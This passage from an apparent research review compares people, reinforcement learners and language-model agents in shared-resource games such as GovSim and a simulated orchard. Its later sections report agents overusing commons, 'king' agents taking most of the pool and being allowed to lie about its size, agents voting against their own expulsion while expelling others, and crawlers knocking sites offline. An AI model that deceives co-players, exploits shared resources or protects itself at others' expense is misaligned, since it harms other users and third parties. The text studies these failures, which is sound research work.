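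Territories also appeared among both agents and people, but they arose differently. The lone tagger of 2017 kept rivals out by force, whereas the laboratory groups agreed on boundaries or were given them by the experimenters. This difference may reflect the available actions as much as the players, since the agents had a beam but no language, while the people could talk but had no means of force beyond a two-token fine, which could not physically keep anyone out of an area. An experiment that gave people both language and a beam would show whether they still prefer agreement when they can use force.

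Fines worked better among some of the simulated agents. In Hughes and colleagues' 2018 study, fines from a single agent could make the others harvest less. Each fine took 50 points from the target, which had many episodes to connect the loss with overharvesting. A person who loses two tokens a few times in four minutes has much less information to learn from. When people can talk, they can explain in one sentence what a learner would otherwise have to infer from many penalties.

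People also make promises, and they can change the rules between periods. An independent learner can reach a convention only if its own rewards lead it there step by step. The Maine fishers and the citizens of Törbel could propose a rule, explain why it was needed and hold each other to it before anyone had tried it.

*Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) compared groups of people with separate groups of learning agents in Cleanup, where players were either anonymous or able to identify each other. According to the abstract, the agents reproduced the difference between these conditions seen in people. Both kinds of group also solved the problem by taking turns, although other solutions were available. This is the closest match so far between human and simulated behaviour in such a game. Because the researchers designed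 the agents to model cooperation based on reputation, the match shows that such a motive can produce the human pattern, but not that people acquire the behaviour in the way the agents do.

### A planner trained on imitations of people

The planner that divided resource pools on a network has been tested only in simulation, and *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* lists human participants as future work. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with human participants in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, but they used a different game.

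Four people depend on a pool that holds up to 200 units. In each round, a manager divides the pool among them, and each player chooses how much to return and keeps the rest as earnings. Returned units grow by 40%, but the pool never recovers if it reaches zero. An equal share of a full pool is 50 units. If everyone returns about 36 and keeps 14, the pool fills up again. If one player keeps all 50 while the others still return 36, that player earns about 36 more in that round, but the pool shrinks to about 150.

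Koster and colleagues built their planner in stages:

1. They recorded 537 games in which people played under simple allocation rules or an early version of the planner.
2. They trained neural networks to predict what a participant would return, given the current offers, the previous returns and the size of the pool. These networks became virtual players.
3. They trained the planner by reinforcement learning to maximise the virtual players' total earnings over 40 rounds.
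4. They tested the planner on new participants.

The first experiment had 640 participants in 160 groups, with 40 groups for each way of dividing the pool. Proportional allocation divided the pool in proportion to each player's returns in the last round, and mixed allocation averaged the proportional and equal allocations.

| Allocation | Total earnings | Gini coefficient | Lasted 40 rounds with at least one player | Lasted 40 rounds with all four |
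|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | lowest | about 0.1 | 5% | 5% |
| Mixed | low | about 0.1 | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional | highest of the fixed rules | just under 0.4 | 60% | 0% |
| Planner | about 150% above proportional | just over 0.2 | 65% | 55% |

The paper gives the last figure as 55% "of these" games, meaning the 26 that lasted. No whole number of games out of 26 comes to 55%, but 22 out of 40 does, so the table lists the figure as a share of all 40 games.

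As in the network study, equal allocation rewarded free-riding and proportional allocation created a poverty trap. Under the proportional rule, a player who returned nothing even once was permanently excluded, and games often ended with a single player maintaining the pool as, in effect, its sole owner. The equal and mixed groups had low Gini coefficients because they had little to share.

The planner combined high earnings with wide participation, which the fixed rules failed to do. However, it did not keep the pool going significantly longer than proportional allocation, or keep significantly more players active than mixed allocation. Among the planner's games that lasted to the end, those with higher earnings were also more equal, although its training had rewarded only total earnings.

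### What the planner had learned

Koster and colleagues found that the planner shared more equally when the pool was full and concentrated its offers on reliable players when the pool was low. They confirmed this by giving the planner false information about the size of the pool. The planner also cut off players who returned too little, but typically for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. Its offers were most closely related to what the player returned in the same round, whereas offers under proportional allocation follow a player's earlier returns. Koster and colleagues interpret this as coaxing players to contribute.

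They then wrote a simple rule to imitate this policy. It mixes equal and proportional allocation, and the weight on the equal part is

w = (R / 200)²²

where *R* is the size of the pool. At 150 units the weight is about 0.002, so a player who returned nothing last time gets almost nothing. At 190 it is 0.32, and the same player gets about 15 units, enough to start contributing again. The rule lets the most reliable players rebuild the pool first and readmits the others once it is nearly full.

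In a second experiment, with 40 groups per condition, groups earned as much under the simple rule as under the planner, with less inequality. Koster and colleagues then trained new virtual players and a new planner on 990 games. In a third experiment, with 80 groups per condition, groups earned more under the new planner than under the simple rule, but inequality was again higher. Participants preferred the simple rule, rating it fairer and easier to understand, and were more willing to play under it again. Part of that preference may come from the instructions, which explained how the simple rule worked but described only the planner's goal.

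These experiments can show whether an allocation method works on people in this game, because the researchers assigned methods at random and tested them on people who had not supplied the training data. The virtual players also predicted results under the simple rule, which was not in their training data. But they only imitate existing human behaviour, so their accuracy is not evidence that people learn in a similar way to agents trained in an orchard game.

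Small stakes and short games limit how far the results generalize. Participants came from the UK and the US, earned around £15 an hour and spent at most about 35 minutes on the task. They could not talk to each other, so the planner was never compared with communication, the remedy that worked best in the earlier experiments. The planner also had more power than most real authorities, since nobody could take more than it offered. A fishery would need enforceable quotas to have nearly as much control.

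Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025), in *From self-interest to collective action*, gave people a default amount to take from a shared resource. People took more when the default was high and less when it was low, but both effects faded during the game. The planner's effect was more lasting. In Koster and colleagues' fourth experiment, 80 groups played three games in a row, and earnings rose from the first game to the third under the planner but fell under proportional allocation.

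### People and machines in the same group

No published experiment seems to have had people and trained reinforcement learners harvest the same commons. The nearest case is *How experience affects sustainable behavior when sharing a common pool resource* (2026), in which 351 people each shared a resource with three computer players scripted to cooperate if the participant did. Most participants improved over three games, but only 9% found a sustainable strategy that earned more than quick overuse. The study attributes part of this failure to the difficulty of learning how the resource and the partners would respond. Distrust of selfish partners cannot fully explain it, because the computer players were willing to cooperate.

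Other experiments mix people and machines in games without a regrowing stock. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), people contributed similar amounts to a public good whether the researchers labelled a bot in their group as human or as AI. In both cases, contributions started at 40–50 tokens and fell to 30–40 over ten rounds. Communication may matter in these games too. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, 1,152 people played social dilemmas with language-model agents that could communicate. People cooperated as much with agents given a fair persona as with human partners, but less with selfish or unconditionally cooperative agents.

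*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) used larger groups. Each room had 20 players choosing between roads, of whom 5, 10 or 15 were language-model agents. Human seats filled first in the rooms with more people, so differences between the rooms may partly reflect who arrived early. A commons experiment that varied the share of trained agents would have to avoid this problem.

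## Simulations with language-model agents

The people in the laboratory experiments understood the game before they started playing, and some could talk about it. Agents that run on language models have the same two advantages. They are already trained on a vast amount of text, read the rules in words and, in many studies, discuss what to do. Their network weights usually stay fixed during play, so whatever they learn from the game has to fit into the notes or history in their prompts.

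Researchers have tested both language models and Q-learners in GovSim's fishery, using the same metrics. More than half of the language models tested in 2024 emptied the lake within a month or so, as did the independent Q-learners that Bharadwaj and colleagues trained. But the comparison is unfair in both directions. A Q-learner starts with no information that fish can run out, while a language model has probably been trained on text about the tragedy of the commons, but the Q-learner practises for a million steps and the language model gets one attempt. They also pursue different things, since a Q-learner learns only from its reward, whereas a language model may hold back out of caution or because restraint is common in the text it learned from.

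### GovSim in 2024

Piatti and colleagues gave all five agents in a group the same model and ran each model 15 times, five times in each of the three scenarios. Of the 13 models in their main results, eight never kept the resource going for 12 months. GPT-4o did best, with 8 successful runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 7, GPT-4 Turbo with 6, Qwen-110B with 3 and GPT-4 with 1. Even GPT-4o's agents averaged 66 units each, when they could have taken 120 sustainably.

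Communication helped the agents, as it did people. When the researchers removed discussions from the games played by the four most successful models, the agents overused the resource by 22%. A language model classified 54% of the agents' utterances as negotiation, 45% as sharing information, and only 1% as punishment or excuses.

Piatti and colleagues also tried universalization, a form of moral reasoning that involves considering what would happen if everybody did the same. They added a sentence to each agent's memory stating that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a given amount. On average, groups lasted four months longer and each agent collected 29 more units. However, the sentence also gave agents the sustainable limit. In a separate test, models that had to choose a catch by themselves picked a sustainable one at most 30% of the time, so much of the benefit may have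 come from not having to calculate the limit.

Successful groups were also vulnerable to selfish newcomers. When one joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53% to 33%, and equality fell from 0.94 to 0.72. In one run, the original members persuaded the newcomer to take less.

### Newer models

Later models have done better on similar lakes. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3. In 72.5% of the 40 runs without any rule-making, the lake lasted 12 rounds with at least one agent alive. But these agents starved if they had less than 7 tons a month, and that requirement may have made restraint easier by suggesting a catch below the sustainable 10 tons.

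The symmetric game in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* produced even better results. Four agents share a pool worth $120, which doubles after each round up to that limit. GPT-5, o3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B all sustained the pool in five runs out of five, while o4-mini did so in two. GPT-4o had succeeded in only 8 of 15 GovSim runs in 2024, so a newer generation of models cannot explain its perfect score here. The payoffs may explain the difference. Each agent receives a quarter of whatever the group leaves in the pool, so an agent that takes another $3 gains 1 point but immediately loses 0.75. In GovSim, agents receive nothing that month for the fish they leave in the lake.

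Even the strongest models in these studies failed to preserve an orchard. In OpenSocialJax, Guo and colleagues tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, in groups of five agents that could not communicate. They hid some of the rules but told the agents in the prompt that a patch eaten bare would never regrow. Every group still stripped the orchard in every trial. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average return, 13.5 points per agent, followed by GPT-6 Sol with 10.2. The other six scored between 8.3 and 9.3, close to the score of a simple program that ate apples as fast as it could.

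The Claude agents' notes show how restraint broke down. After the first of five trials on the same map, one agent decided never to take the last three apples in a patch, and the orchard lasted longest in the second trial. From the third trial on, almost all the agents concluded that holding back did not benefit them, because others took the apples they spared. Something similar happens to independent learners, but these agents adapted to one another through written notes instead of changes to their networks.

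When one Claude agent joined four agents running on other models, it also stopped restraining its harvest, and the orchard disappeared as quickly as it did without Claude. In the Cleanup version, a single Claude agent kept the river usable by cleaning more as others stopped, although its own return fell sharply. One agent can do the cleaning that others don't, but it cannot stop them from eating the apples it leaves.

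### When one agent can take everything

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* also tested unequal power, using a design from experiments with people. Three subordinates first take up to $30 each from the pool. A boss then sees what they took and can also take up to $30. In another version, a king replaces the boss and can take everything that is left. In the final version, the king also announces the size of the pool beforehand and may lie about it. The table shows the percentage of five runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds.

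| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Average survival fell from 90% to 47% when one agent moved last as a boss, even though a boss has the same limit as its subordinates and, unlike a king, can't take the whole pool. GPT-4o mini as king took an average of 96% of what remained each round, and the pool collapsed after the first round. GPT-4o as king held back until the last round and then took a large share, which is sensible for a selfish player that knows when the game ends.

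The leader's extraction rate does not fully explain the results. GPT-5 took an average of about 37% of the remainder per round both as boss and as king, but the pool survived every run under the boss and lasted only about four rounds under the king. The average does not show whether the leader took an unusually large share in a single round, and it excludes what the subordinates took.

Leadership can help if it works through persuasion. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) let agents in a version of GovSim elect leaders based on their proposed policies. Groups with elected leaders had higher welfare and survived longer than groups with unelected leaders or none. The elected leaders set an agenda, but each agent still chose its own catch.

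### Agents that write their own laws

The lasting communities Ostrom studied made and changed their own rules, and Rehm gave agents a similar power. After each harvest, any of the five agents could propose a law as a short Python program, which might cap catches, move savings between members or expel a member. A checker tested the program on a copy of the game and showed voters its immediate effects. If a majority approved, the law ran in every later round.

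Rehm compared three lakes. The first could always feed everybody. The second shrank until it could no longer quite feed five agents, though early surpluses could cover the gap. The third shrank to a capacity of 56 tons and then regrew 28 tons a round, exactly enough for four agents. The table shows how often a community lasted 12 rounds without a member starving, with 40 runs per row.

| Lake | Conditions | No starvation | Average members left |
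|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | no laws | 52.5% | 3.1 |
| Plentiful | laws | 75.0% | 4.0 |
| Shrinking | no laws | 5.0% | 0.5 |
| Shrinking | laws | 5.0% | 0.6 |
| Too small for five | no laws | 0% | 0.5 |
| Too small for five | laws | 2.5% | 0.5 |
| Too small for five | laws, extended reasoning | 27.5% | 0.8 |
| Too small for five | laws, one agent decides | 15.0% | 0.5 |
| Too small for five | laws, 100 tons in a treasury | 27.5% | 1.4 |

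Laws seemed to help on the plentiful lake, but the gain was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. On the smallest lake, extended reasoning and a treasury had the same success rate, but all 11 successes with extended reasoning involved expelling members, whereas 10 of the 11 with a treasury kept all five. Expulsions still count as success because the measure rules out only starvation. The averages imply that the successful groups with extended reasoning ended with fewer than three members, although the lake could have fed four.

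Without extended reasoning, agents often proposed expulsions but rarely approved them. Laws whose preview named a victim made up 17% of proposals across the three lakes, and only 1.6% of them passed. Rehm then replayed one law with different previews. It passed 8% of the time when the removal was immediate and the preview named the victim, but 55% of the time when the removal was set for a future crisis and the preview showed no effects. A difference remained even when voters were shown the full program.

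Agents also protected themselves. Qwen 3.5 122B approved its own proposals 85% of the time when they turned out to remove another agent, but 3% of the time when they removed the agent that proposed them. On a fixed ballot, approval of an agent's own removal ranged from 2.5% to 91% depending on one framing sentence about duty or self-interest, so these votes are weak evidence of a model's settled preferences.

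### A shared energy reserve

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested agents that could neither talk to each other nor make rules. Four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3 each ran a household-like unit with surplus electricity by day and demand by night. They could store energy privately, contribute to a shared reserve, draw from it or cut their own demand. They were instructed to keep their own service running, with no mention of preserving the reserve.

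The reserve regrows fastest at an intermediate level, as a field of tokens does when it is half full. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied the speed of regrowth while keeping demand the same. All three models preserved the reserve when demand was at or below its maximum regrowth, but overdrew it when demand was 10% or 20% higher than that. In the 20% case, the average reserve fell below its most productive level by rounds 5 to 7, which left less energy for the same agents later.

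The researchers calculated that restraint was feasible. With a discount factor of 0.95, a planner serving the whole group would preserve the reserve, and so would four self-interested users who each planned ahead. The agents' behaviour looked more like that of users who care less about the future, and the researchers call them "impatient optimisers".

A simpler possible explanation is that the agents just asked for what they needed each night, without weighing the future at all. In the 20% case, their early requests averaged 1.21 times the fastest regrowth, and demand was 1.2 times the fastest regrowth. Changing the instruction to mention service over the whole run would help to distinguish impatience from a literal reading of the task.

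### Groups of hundreds

Calling a language model for every decision is expensive, so most groups are small. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked models to write a strategy in words and then turn it into a program. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 strategies per game for a user who cared about the group and 512 for a selfish one. The programs then played in groups of up to 256 without calling the models again.

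In the common-pool game, each player chooses every round between a restrained harvest and one twice as large. A full stock recovers completely if everyone is restrained, but is gone in one round if everyone takes the larger amount. Players see the stock and how many others were restrained, but not who they were. Groups of only cooperative Claude or GPT strategies did well at every size. Gemini's cooperative strategies did well in groups of four, but in groups of 64 they achieved only half of the possible welfare, on a scale from the worst outcome to the best.

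Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users with higher payoffs. After 2,000 generations in groups of four, users reached 91% of the possible welfare and 56% had chosen the cooperative attitude. In groups of 64, they reached 15% of the possible welfare and only 19% were cooperative. By chance, some groups of four contain only cooperators, who earn enough to attract imitators. Groups of 64 are nearly always mixed, which favours selfish members. Random groups also favoured selfish members in Wang and colleagues' evolving orchard.

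This result depends on how users imitate each other, and the strategies could not communicate or change between games. It therefore shows a pressure towards overuse in large groups but does not predict how quickly real users would give in to it.

### Training language models in the orchard

Most of these studies tested models without further training. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) instead used reinforcement learning to train small models on Commons Harvest. Untrained models that had to choose individual steps collected no apples, so the researchers let the models choose from a list of feasible actions, such as eating a particular apple, and had a conventional program handle the movement. Each of the seven agents had its own trainable add-on to a shared model, and all learned from the group's total harvest.

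With the menu alone, agents collected about 77 apples and stripped all six patches by around step 200 of 400. After training, they collected about 98, and two or three patches survived to the end. About two agents harvested while the rest waited. The total rose by only about a quarter, so a reader looking only at efficiency would have missed much of the change. Equality would probably have been low, since two agents who split all the apples evenly in a group of seven would score only 0.29.

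Because the agents were trained on a shared reward, those that waited lost no reward by doing so. Individual rewards may instead discourage cooperation. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning made models more opportunistic in two-player dilemmas, although they had initially tended to cooperate. Models trained with a method that accounts for how the other player learns achieved better joint results and resisted exploitation. Neither study trains models on their own harvests from a shared resource, which would be the closest counterpart to the 2017 experiment.

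### Which metrics survived the move

Piatti and colleagues modelled their metrics on those of Perolat and colleagues. They kept efficiency and equality, replaced the average time of rewards with survival time, and added over-usage. They dropped the peace metric because fishers in GovSim cannot remove each other.

A metric's meaning can also change when it is used in a different simulation. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* uses GovSim's efficiency metric, which counts only what agents take. But its agents also earn money from what they leave, and the group earns most if nobody takes anything. With equal agents, GPT-5 scored a perfect 1.00 on efficiency and earned $925, while GPT-4o scored 0.81 and earned $1,052. The energy study's reserve gap is a more useful measure of sustainability because it tracks how far and for how long the stock stays below its most productive level.

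Newer studies again allow agents to be removed, but usually don't measure peace. Rehm's agents can expel members, and the fishery in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) has reports and bans. In OpenSocialJax, a beam sends its target back to a starting point and freezes it for 12 steps. One GPT-6 Sol agent's prompt records that others had hit it three times in the first 40 steps, but the main results cover returns, inequality and the orchard's lifetime, not how often agents fired the beam. The peace metric would help to show whether a resource lasted because agents held back or because fewer of them were harvesting.

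### Wording, memory and deployed agents

Small changes to a prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* tested prompts that stated how favourably agents regarded each other, how much they trusted each other or how far they followed each other's proposals. In groups of three, entirely positive relations gave higher sustainability scores than entirely negative ones in 10 of 12 comparisons, with confidence intervals above zero. But positive relations did not reliably give higher scores than prompts without these statements, and stating that relations were neutral also changed the results. Negative relations may therefore reduce sustainability more than positive relations improve it.

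Agents' behaviour also depends on what the prompt asks them to reason about. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had agents play GovSim without communication. Agents that predicted what the others would do collected 207 units in total, while agents that used the same information to work out how to divide the task collected 400. Training text may also shift behaviour, and *Social Priors* (2026) uses the GovSim fishery to test models further trained on descriptions of AI users as prosocial or antisocial.

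Memorisation is harder to rule out. GovSim's code and prompts have been public since 2024, and *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes the game in detail. A newer model may have been trained on this material and may simply repeat the answer that each fisher should take 10 tons. Changing the growth rate, the number of agents and the story would show whether the model can work out the answer. OpenSocialJax hides some of its rules, partly to test whether agents can adapt, but its agents could still recognise a commons.

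The simulations that most resemble deployed agents are those in which the agents cannot communicate and have no common owner. Willis and colleagues give the example of many assistants using the same rate-limited online service, where each serves its own user and heavy use slows the service for everyone. They also cite automated crawlers that gathered training data so aggressively that they knocked some small code-hosting sites offline. The simulations show that agents can cause this kind of overuse without intending harm, and that testing one agent at a time would miss it. They do not give a failure rate for a real service, because its operator can impose quotas or charge for use, and the energy reserve, the orchard and the game with hundreds of players had neither quotas nor charges.
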